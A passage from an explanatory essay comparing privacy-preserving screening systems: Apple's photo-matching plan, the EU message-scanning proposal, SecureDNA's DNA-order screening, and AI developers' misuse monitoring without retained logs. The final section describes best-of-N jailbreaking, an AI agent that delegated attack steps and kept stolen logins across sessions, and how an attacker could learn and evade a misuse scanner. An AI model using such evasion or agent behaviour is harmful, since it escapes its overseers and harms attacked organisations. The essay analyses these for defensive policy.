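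Apple's account of its safety margin is less exact. It compared 100 million innocent photographs with NCMEC's fingerprints and found three false matches. Apple then assumed a rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times higher, but described the margin as "two orders of magnitude", or 100 times. It also found no false matches among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, but a test of that size cannot rule out a rate of several in a million for such images. The threshold of 30 matches is high enough that these uncertainties matter little. Even at six false matches per million, the chance of reaching it in a library of 100,000 photographs is below 1 in 10³⁹.

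The assumption that false matches are independent matters much more. People take many photos of the same thing, and if one frame matches a listed fingerprint, nearly identical frames may match it too. Exact duplicates with the same identifier would count once, but Bhowmick and colleagues allow two separate photos to have the same fingerprint, and each would count towards the threshold. In an extreme case, the 100,000 photos might consist of 2,500 bursts of 40 frames, with every frame in a burst matching or none. The expected number of false matches would still be 0.1, but one matching burst would be enough to pass the threshold, and the chance of at least one is about 2,500 in a million, or 1 in 400.

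Real libraries are much more varied than that, so the true risk is probably far below 1 in 400. The example shows that 3 in 10⁶³ comes from a simplified model and is not a measured error rate. Apple's threat model gives no measurement of how often false matches occur together in one account. Deliberate attacks also break the assumption, because someone might craft innocent-looking images that all match. The second fingerprinting method and the human reviewers were meant to catch such cases, so a wrong flag would usually have led to an Apple employee looking at private photos rather than to a police report.

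### Who controls the list

The cryptography hides photos that are not on the list, whatever the list contains. Apple could not inspect the abuse images because American law allowed NCMEC, but not Apple, to hold them. Apple's threat model therefore assumed that an organisation might submit other images, by mistake or because a government forced it to.

To guard against this, Apple would accept a fingerprint only if at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had independently submitted it. If an American organisation submitted images A, B and C, and a foreign one submitted B, C and D, the list would contain only B and C. A government that forced its own organisation to add a protest poster would achieve nothing unless an organisation under another government added it too. This divided control more strongly than Clipper did, since Clipper's two keyholders both answered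 to the American president. However, abuse images known in only one country would go undetected, and the rule offered little protection against two governments that cooperated.

Apple planned to put the same list on every phone in the world, so that it could not secretly give one person a different list. It would publish a short code identifying each version, which customers could compare with the code on their own phones. Outside auditors could visit Apple to confirm that the list contained only fingerprints that the organisations had in common. The audit was important because the cryptography alone would not stop Apple from hiding extra entries in the list's empty places, as Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge. The auditors could confirm where the entries came from, but they would not see the original images and would have to trust the organisations about what the images showed.

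Critics mostly worried about what Apple might search for later. A fingerprint of a banned cartoon works exactly like a fingerprint of an abuse image, so the system could search for either. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation feared governments would use the system for mass surveillance. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it a backdoor in the title of his post, *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage* (2021), which also noted reports of dissent inside Apple. Pinkas vouched for the cryptography in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, another review that Apple published. He wrote that the system could reveal nothing about content that was not CSAM, but this is true only as long as the list of fingerprints contains nothing else.

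Apple replied that changing the list would not be enough. Its reviewers would check whether matching pictures actually showed child abuse, so they would not report a banned cartoon. A government would have to corrupt organisations in two jurisdictions and also force Apple's reviewers to cooperate. Apple said it would refuse any request to add other images or to have reviewers report them. It also pointed out that researchers could inspect the software on the phone, which would make a secret change to the program risky.

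These safeguards would make it difficult to misuse the system secretly, but they would do much less against a government that changes the law. Apple could alter the two-country rule, the threshold and the reviewers' instructions, and its promise to refuse government demands would be hard to keep in a country that made refusal illegal. Britain's secret order to Apple in 2025 shows that governments do make such demands. A phone owner could avoid the scanning by turning off iCloud Photos, but a later law could remove that option too.

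Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the plan with different alternatives. In 2021 Apple held the keys to its customers' iCloud photos, so it could have searched all of them on its servers, and a government could have ordered it to. The plan would have revealed far less than such a search. Critics compared it with a phone that does not search its owner's photos at all. Checking photos on the phone also works when the company cannot read what it stores, so Apple could have kept using the method after a move to end-to-end encryption, in which only users' devices hold the keys. This appealed to people who wanted both encryption and detection, but it also meant that encryption would no longer protect customers from a search.

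### Apple's withdrawal

Apple postponed the launch within a month of the announcement, according to an update to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. In December 2022, Apple told *Wired* that it had dropped the plan. The same day, it announced that customers could choose end-to-end encryption for their iCloud photos, which would prevent Apple from searching them on its servers.

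Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, asked it to resume the work. Erik Neuenschwander, who was responsible for user privacy and child safety at Apple, replied that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He also wrote that scanning for one type of content would make bulk surveillance possible and could create a desire to search encrypted messages for other types of content. Apple had concluded that it could not carry out the plan without endangering its users' security and privacy.

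This was close to the argument Apple had tried to rebut two years earlier. Apple also had a commercial reason to retreat, since it advertises its products as private and the plan had damaged that reputation. Its reversal is therefore weak evidence about how well the safeguards would have held, and nobody tested them against a real government demand. Child-safety groups can fairly object that the decision had victims too, because known abuse images in encrypted accounts now go unnoticed unless someone finds them another way.

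Apple kept a separate feature that warns children before they open or send a sexually explicit picture. Software on the phone detects these pictures without comparing them to a list of known images, and Apple said in 2021 that the feature never produces reports for Apple or the police. A government would find this feature harder to turn against users, but it does nothing to catch adults who collect abuse images.

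### The European Union's message-scanning proposal

In May 2022, while Apple's plan was on hold, the European Commission proposed a law that could have made similar scanning compulsory for messages. Opponents call it "Chat Control". According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body to order a service to scan its users' messages, including encrypted ones. An order could last up to 24 months for abuse images and 12 months for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Rudl (2026) notes in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the draft included client-side scanning, which checks messages on the user's device before encryption.

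Detecting grooming and new abuse images also requires a different kind of technology. Apple's system could look only for copies of known pictures, whereas software that looks for new material has to interpret pictures or conversations. If such software wrongly flagged one innocent photo in a thousand, a library of 100,000 photos would produce about 100 false matches, and a threshold of 30 matches would flag nearly everyone with a library that size. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organisation, has defended matching against known images as effective and privacy-preserving. That defence does not extend to software that detects grooming or new images.

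The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version of the law in November 2023. Member state governments, negotiating through the Council, took two more years to agree on a position. Denmark, which was chairing the Council, proposed removing the compulsory orders, and the dispute then shifted to voluntary scanning. Companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft already scan unencrypted messages under a temporary exemption from European privacy rules.

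That exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. The European Parliament had rejected an extension in March by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. In July it accepted a new one on the condition that it exclude "communications to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied", as quoted in its *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The words "will be" extend the exclusion to client-side scanning, which happens before encryption. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the earlier exemption had still allowed such scanning. The Council agreed to the new rules, which run until 3 April 2028.

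Negotiators were still working on permanent rules in early December 2026. In June they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, but they disagreed about whom companies could scan and for what. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* describes a leaked German diplomatic cable, according to which at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's negotiators wanted to limit searches to specific users, with a judge's approval, and to known material. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any law permitting mass surveillance would fail in court.

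Ireland, which chaired the Council in late 2026, then suggested combining the two approaches. heise online's *Chat scanning* reports that a paper of 27 November would make the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent and add compulsory orders aimed at individual users or particular parts of a service. Ireland also proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules, according to netzpolitik.org's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on users' devices before encryption. In a letter against indiscriminate scanning, more than 600 scientists from 34 countries said that even the detection of known images was not reliable enough.

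The proposal gives some support to the critics of Apple's plan, since governments did ask for encrypted services to be scanned and for the scans to cover more than known images. But they asked openly, and an elected parliament narrowed the request. The next round of talks was due on 8 December 2026. If the talks fail, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, stay in force until April 2028.

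## Screening DNA orders without reading them

Biologists can order custom DNA online by sending a company a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for its building blocks (nucleotides). The company then makes the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories make their own DNA on a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. Many companies check orders for sequences from dangerous viruses and toxins before making the DNA. SecureDNA, a free screening system from a Swiss foundation of the same name, uses cryptography related to Apple's to check orders without letting the screening service read them or the company read the list of hazards.

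### Why DNA orders are a checkpoint

Researchers first built an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, when the DNA cost more than $10 per nucleotide. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) reports that the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold and that the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands. AI could increase that number further. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that anyone who gets a design from an AI model still has to turn it into physical material. For most people, that means ordering synthetic DNA.

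Screening orders can still work when the design came from an open-weight model. It also happens late in the chain of misuse, where Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene, so it leaves people free to ask AI models about biology. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called on the United States to require screening and record-keeping.

Screening does little against governments, which can make DNA themselves. It is also only one of several defences against a pandemic. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article).

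Screening involves two secrets, the customer's design and the list of hazards. Customers want to keep their designs private because a new drug or enzyme may be a valuable trade secret. Governments already publish the names of many regulated pathogens, but a complete and current list of hazards would show everyone which newly discovered viruses scientists fear most. Knowing exactly what a system checks would also help people get past it.

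### How SecureDNA checks an order

SecureDNA's program runs on the seller's computer or on the benchtop machine. It first cuts the order into overlapping pieces, called windows, that are 30 or 42 nucleotides long. An order of 100 nucleotides contains 71 windows of 30 nucleotides, because a window can start at any position from 1 to 71. The program also translates the order into the proteins it could encode and cuts those into windows of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

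The system checks each order against a database of windows from the listed sequences, along with altered versions that would probably still work. The database's builders remove any window that also occurs in a known unregulated sequence. The system can then look for exact matches, so no expert has to judge how closely an order resembles a pathogen.

Scrambling both sides' windows with the same one-way function would not keep them secret, because anyone could scramble sequences from public gene databases and look for the same results, which would reveal much of the list and the orders. A secret key prevents this only if neither side holds it. In its photo-matching system, Apple planned to hold the secret number itself. SecureDNA uses Shamir's secret sharing to divide the key among a separate group of computers, the keyservers. Shamir helped design the system, as did Ronald Rivest, who argued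 against key escrow in 1997.

The keyservers can use a key that none of them has. In the earlier example of secret sharing, three holders shared the number 7 by holding 10, 13 and 16, and any two could recover it. Suppose that the key is 7, the keyservers hold those shares, and a window of DNA corresponds to the number 4. The seller's program blinds the 4 by multiplying it by a random number, here 2, so the keyservers see only 8. The first keyserver multiplies 8 by its share, 10, and returns 80. The second multiplies 8 by 13 and returns 104. The program takes twice the first answer minus the second, which is the same step back along the line that recovered the secret, and gets 56. It then halves this to undo the blinding and gets 28, which is the window's number multiplied by the key, 4 × 7.

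Neither keyserver had access to the window or the result, and nobody assembled the full key. The real system replaces these small numbers with points on an elliptic curve, as Apple's system did. It has five keyservers and needs any three of them.

The program sends its results to the database, which stores the listed windows in the same disguised form. If 28 is among the entries, the order contains a listed window. This check doesn't require identifying the sequence behind any entry. The keyservers also limit how fast anyone can submit windows, so that nobody can discover the list by trying sequences in bulk. They replace their shares every week or two, so an intruder would have to break into three keyservers between replacements to steal the key.

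The seller gets back one of three answers, "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated statement that it checked the order against a particular version of the database. The seller could show this statement to a regulator or a court. In an earlier version of the same paper, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explained that the decision was final for benchtop machines but only advice to companies. No software can stop a company from making what it likes on machines it controls.

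Screening reveals the total length of every order to the database, and may also reveal whether two sellers' orders have windows in common. The database logs which listed windows matched and which seller sent them, but not which customer placed the order. It can therefore be used to detect patterns across the industry that no single seller would see.

### Speed and error rates

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA, totaling 67 million nucleotides, that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. About 96% of the sequences had no match. The system recommended denying 0.27% of all the sequences unless the customer had an exemption.

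Thirty of the denials were false alarms, about one in 5,000 sequences and one in 14 denials. All thirty sequences came from relatives or mutants of listed viruses, and none of these variants were in GenBank, a public database of gene sequences. At current order volumes, the team expects about four wrong denials a day worldwide, compared with about 50 requests from scientists with a legitimate need for a listed sequence. In the 2024 version, Baum and colleagues reported no false alarms because they did not count denials of close relatives of listed pathogens as false alarms.

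The system caught every controlled sequence in the test. However, a program that looks for exact matches should find whatever is on its list, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar threats. The team also ran the tests itself, on orders that confidentiality agreements keep private. Studies have found gaps in DNA screening in general, and *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixes are under way. Baum and colleagues expect advances in protein design to gradually make screening less effective.

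Speed and cost seem unlikely to limit SecureDNA's use. In one demonstration it screened 40 million nucleotides in under ten minutes, using rented computing that cost the customer 61 cents. The team estimates that its current hardware can screen more than 4 trillion nucleotides a year, enough to cover world production through 2029. It also estimates that running the servers in a shared data centre would cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year.

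### Exemptions for approved laboratories

Vaccine researchers and others need listed sequences for legitimate work. SecureDNA lets them attach an exemption certificate to an order, which makes the database ignore matches to particular hazards. A lab developing a poultry vaccine, for instance, could ask its institution's biosafety officer for an exemption covering dangerous strains of bird flu. Once the officer signs it, members of the lab can order sequences from those strains, but only for delivery to the lab's registered address. They must prove who they are with a physical security key or a one-time code. Each order also triggers a notice to the head of the lab, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

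The officer's authority comes from a chain of certificates. In the 2024 design, the SecureDNA Foundation certifies national biosafety authorities, which certify local officers, who certify the heads of laboratories. This leaves most decisions to people who know the laboratory. An early MIT Media Lab project page described exemptions as protection against abuse of the screening system for individual or commercial gain, because an institution or government could overrule a block. But a scientist whose institution or government refuses to approve the work still could not get an exemption.

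### Screening on the seller's own machines

Most sellers that screen can see both the order and the list. They run a program that compares the order with databases of known sequences, and experts review the uncertain matches. The Common Mechanism, from the international biosecurity organisation IBBIS, is an open-source program that sellers can run on their own computers.

This method does not expose the customer's design to anyone new, because the seller has to read the order to make it. SecureDNA's privacy matters more when a seller would otherwise send orders to an outside screening service. It also matters for benchtop machines, which some laboratories buy to keep their designs from sellers.

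An open program leaves less power at the centre. Nobody can remotely cut off a seller that has its own copy, and outsiders can inspect what the program looks for. But people who want to get past it can inspect it too, and its public list cannot include hazards that must stay secret. A seller could change the program's settings or skip the check, and a regulator would find this hard to detect without testing the seller or examining its records. SecureDNA's signed statements are better evidence that a check took place.

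NIST compared screening tools by sending their developers a test set without the answers. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. Some disagreements arose because the developers defined dangerous sequences differently. For familiar hazards, who writes the definition may therefore matter as much as which technology is used.

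SecureDNA differs more clearly from other tools in window length. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that most tools in use start at 50 nucleotides by default, compared with SecureDNA's 30.

### Who controls SecureDNA

Dividing the key is meant to keep any one party from reading the orders or the list. Someone who controlled three of the five keyservers could use the key to test known sequences against the disguised ones, and so learn about both the orders and the list. The operators of any three keyservers could also stop the system by shutting them down.

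How much protection this gives depends on who runs the keyservers. Baum and colleagues call them "trusted third parties" in their 2026 paper, but in the 2024 version they wrote that the keyservers and the database ran "on machines operated by SecureDNA". In the 2026 paper, they place the five keyservers in several geographic zones to keep the service running if some fail. If the Foundation runs them all, a hacker who breaks into two learns nothing about the key, but the Foundation's leaders, or a government that could compel them, could bring three together, which is the same weakness that Clipper's two keyholders had.

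The Foundation could correct this with its existing cryptography by handing the keyservers to institutions under different governments and making sure that no country had three. The designers come from universities and institutes in Denmark, the United States, China and Israel, among other places, and they took no government money for the 2024 work to stay neutral. That makes such a division easier to imagine than it was for Clipper, but the keyservers would still need independent operators, even with neutral designers.

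The Foundation also has power through its certificates, which sellers and manufacturers of benchtop machines need to submit orders for screening. If a law made screening compulsory and SecureDNA were the only approved system, the Foundation could shut a seller out of the market. It has much less power while companies can use other tools.

By default, the list combines published export controls and national regulations with viruses that SecureDNA's team selects from the scientific literature. Sellers can ask for a different selection. In 2024, every entry was a publicly known hazard, and a customer whose order was denied could see what the order had matched. The designers hope that countries will later be able to add threats without publicly acknowledging them. This could lead to a dispute like the one over Apple's secret list, because outsiders could not tell a new pathogen from a competitor's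 drug. A customer would notice if the system wrongly denied an order, but not if it only logged the match. By 2024, the Foundation had published its software except for the code that generates the database, which an auditor of the list would most need to see.

Baum and colleagues also suggest keeping disguised records of all orders and dividing the old keys among trusted authorities, who would release the keys only after a catastrophe so that investigators could trace the DNA. This is a form of key escrow, and customers would have to trust the authorities never to release the keys for a lesser reason.

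### The rules in the United States and Europe

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how private firms in the United States developed screening software in the mid-2000s. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, now voluntarily screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the sale. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

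The American government's 2024 screening framework let each seller choose its own tool, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in 2025 and replaced it on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a service that NIST has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.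 The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy gives NIST much of the power that SecureDNA's designers left to the Foundation and the sellers. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners. This makes it harder for a private operator to add entries for its own benefit, but a single government agency will decide what counts as dangerous and whether a screener has found it. Screeners must also report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, so the cryptography that hides harmless orders will not keep flagged ones private.

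The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, told Science he hopes sellers will screen all their customers anyway. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress. A January 2026 Senate bill, summarised in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders, whoever their customers are. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and pass the result early in the next session.

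The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign sellers want access to the American market. That incentive is weaker for a company with few American customers, and ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA providers at about 34%.

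Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of providers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want published information to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot identify the careless providers. That uncertainty would also make it harder for the public to check how well providers and regulators do their jobs.

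## Monitoring AI use without the developer keeping the logs

AI companies run automated filters on requests to their models, but a filter that judges each request separately can miss misuse that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question is ordinary, but together they may be preparation for a break-in. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen login details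 from one session to the next.

Attackers can also get past safeguards by trying many times. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that checks each request without any record of earlier ones can't detect this pattern.

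Under zero data retention, an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses. Many business customers had contracts that ruled out keeping earlier requests for comparison.

### Summaries instead of transcripts

Anthropic had earlier tried letting software read the conversations and showing its staff only summaries, using a system called *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A Claude model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. The system groups similar descriptions, and the model writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Clio discards groups with too few users, since a summary of a tiny group could describe one person. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, it recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic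 find a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

Clio's privacy depends on a model following its instructions to omit private details, and nobody can prove that it always will. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers a firmer guarantee called differential privacy, under which adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the probability of any given output. Software achieves this by adding random noise to its counts. If the noise is usually about ten conversations, a topic with 5,000 conversations remains visible, while a topic with one disappears. The method is therefore good for studying how people use AI, but the same guarantee makes it nearly useless for catching a lone attacker.

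Other work kept the link to individual accounts. *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (Anthropic researchers, 2025) describes having a model summarise each session and then summarise the summaries, so that human reviewers could find sessions to examine more closely. But the developer still had to hold the conversations, and Anthropic excluded customers with zero-retention agreements from Clio.

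### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. These were Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Fable 5, a widely available version of the same model with extra safeguards. Prompts and responses now had to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Nothing changed for people with individual accounts, since Anthropic already kept their conversations.

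By default, no Anthropic employee could read the data stored under the rule. If automated systems flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. For customers who used the models through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, the data stayed with Amazon or Google.

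Anthropic wrote in a risk report quoted by Axios that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later set out customers' objections. A company that let Anthropic store sensitive data had to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Many customers were also bound by rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to do any human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that these customers accepted review but objected to who would do it.

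The same article points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. If an attacker waited 31 days between two steps, the record of the first would be deleted before the second took place, unless the first had already triggered an alert.

OpenAI announced on 19 August that it could monitor for such patterns and still offer zero retention. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, so it must have started work before OpenAI's announcement, but the risk of losing them to OpenAI surely added to the pressure.

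Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until EFS was ready. For almost three months, some large companies had an arrangement that Anthropic had called inadequate against sophisticated attacks. Anthropic may have judged that banks and other well-known companies were unlikely to attack anyone. But it had also cited the theft of business customers' login details as a reason for monitoring, and a thief who used a bank's login would get the bank's exemption.

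### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers on 23 November 2026 as a public beta, an early version that may still change. With all options on, it works as follows.

1. A customer sends a request. Anthropic's filters check it immediately, as before, and the model answers.
2. The service writes an encrypted record to storage that the customer rents from a cloud company, and deletes its temporary copies. The customer controls the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps a log of every access.
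3. The record stays there for 30 days. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, software written by Anthropic occasionally scans the stored records for 15 minutes at a time. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen login details, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that a case lists the category of harm, its status and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses.
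5. The customer's security team investigates, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert, but it cannot open the transcripts.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian news article citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the records the customer holds may include the model's reasoning and are in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. A team investigating an alert may therefore need its own copies of the conversations. A customer could presumably also stop the scans by withdrawing its key, although Anthropic would be likely to notice.

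Who runs the scanner depends on how the customer reaches the model.

| Service | Who runs the scanning software | Stage in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Probably Anthropic | Public beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Probably Anthropic | Public beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Public beta |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Public beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not announced | Planned |

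Help Net Security reports the arrangements for Bedrock and Google, where all the data stays within the cloud company's systems. The evidence for the "probably" in the first two rows is weaker. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, said of the September design that "Anthropic operates the detection". Anthropic also already handled the stored data on both versions of its own platform under the June rule. However, Metz describes the cloud service as running the software and makes no exception for Anthropic's platform.

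On Bedrock, Anthropic writes the software, Amazon runs it and the customer holds the records. This is better than one company doing everything. But if the customer also rents its storage from Amazon and manages its keys through Amazon's systems, it depends on Amazon at nearly every step, and the split has the same weakness as Clipper's.

A prompt is also exposed while the model is processing it, even if the customer holds the records. The model needs the prompt in readable form, so whoever runs the servers could copy it. Anthropic and the cloud companies have promised that their staff will not review conversations and that they will keep no copies. Customers have to trust these promises, because their keys protect only what reaches their own storage.

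### OpenAI's two systems

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system that automatically looks for patterns across related requests, much as Anthropic's does. The customer can store the content on its own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. When the system finds a risk, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. The system then discards the data it analysed and keeps only these signals, according to OpenAI's *pacing our model development*.

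The one exception is possible child sexual abuse material. American law requires AI companies to report apparent cases, so OpenAI keeps the images its systems flag and has staff review them, even for customers with zero retention.

In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Anthropic has since moved to much the same arrangement as OpenAI. Gogia thought such a system was entirely feasible but hard to verify. Customers have to believe that the software extracts only a category and a severity, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not public when the system was announced. OpenAI promised a white paper for September.

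OpenAI's second system, private inference, is meant to protect prompts while the model processes them ("inference" means running a trained model). *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a system built on secure enclaves and attestation. If it works as described, OpenAI could no longer copy prompts from its own servers, and customers would have evidence of this instead of a promise. OpenAI's misuse filters would have to run inside the protected hardware, because they could not read the prompts anywhere else.

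Private inference is at a much earlier stage than EFS. OpenAI presented it on 29 September and announced on 25 November that a small group of customers was testing it. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical method, the testers, the price or a launch date. Private Safety Processing is further along, as its rollout began in September, according to the Russian article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

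Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from the two companies and their customers. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS in private tests, but all three were potential buyers, and Salesforce and Stripe had also endorsed the system or advised on its design. In their announcements, neither company mentions an outside audit or reports how much misuse the scanner catches or how often it flags innocent customers. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether automated scans find as much misuse as Anthropic's reviewers did with access to the transcripts.

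Meta uses a similar system of enclaves to run AI on WhatsApp messages that it is not supposed to be able to read, and it hired the security company Trail of Bits to audit the system. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that an attacker could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. The first lesson the auditors drew was never to trust data that attestation does not cover. A program can have the fingerprint that customers expect and still leak their messages if it loads a malicious setting after the hardware has taken the fingerprint. The auditors also describe how Meta fixed the problems, so the case is as much evidence for outside audits as it is against enclaves.

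### When the customer is the attacker

Sending the alerts to the customer works well when the customer is a victim. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its account, if an employee is planning an attack, or if one of its AI agents has broken into a database. Its security team also knows which projects are real, so it can probably judge an alert better than a reviewer at Anthropic.

Sending alerts to the customer works badly when the customer is the one misusing the model, because the suspect then learns roughly what the scanner detected. An attacker could use this to find out which activities set off alerts and spread them out more in the next attempt. The customer's report to Anthropic doesn't help either, since an attacker can say that its staff were testing their own defences, as honest security companies do every day.

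Anthropic still has its immediate filters and its own alerts, but without the transcripts it will have trouble telling attackers from honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 organisations use the system and ten of them are fronts for attackers. If the scanner flags nine of those ten and 1% of the honest organisations, Anthropic receives alerts about nine attackers and about 100 honest customers. A reviewer with the transcripts could clear many of the honest ones. Without them, Anthropic has to cut off honest customers, leave attackers connected, or ask customers for the evidence and treat a refusal as suspicious.

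The strongest defence at present is Anthropic's vetting of which organisations are eligible, since an established bank is unlikely to be a front for a criminal gang. Vetting protects less well against an established organisation that abuses its power. Anthropic lists the public sector among the industries it consulted, and a government agency that passed every check could still use a model to track political opponents. Under the June rule, an Anthropic employee might have seen this in a flagged transcript and objected, but under EFS the people who see the transcripts work for the agency. Keeping the logs from the developer reduces its power over its customers, but also removes one of the few outsiders who could notice misuse by a powerful customer.

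An independent reviewer could fill part of this gap. The customer and an outside body might each hold half of the key to flagged transcripts, under an agreement that required the customer to use its half when a serious alert remained unexplained. Developers would still see nothing, and the customer would no longer be the only judge of its own conduct. The outside body would need cleared staff and limits on its own power. Banks have begun to discuss the conditions for human access. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an American industry group, worked with Anthropic on who holds the data and the keys and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to the group's president, Scott DePasquale.

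### Who controls the detection rules

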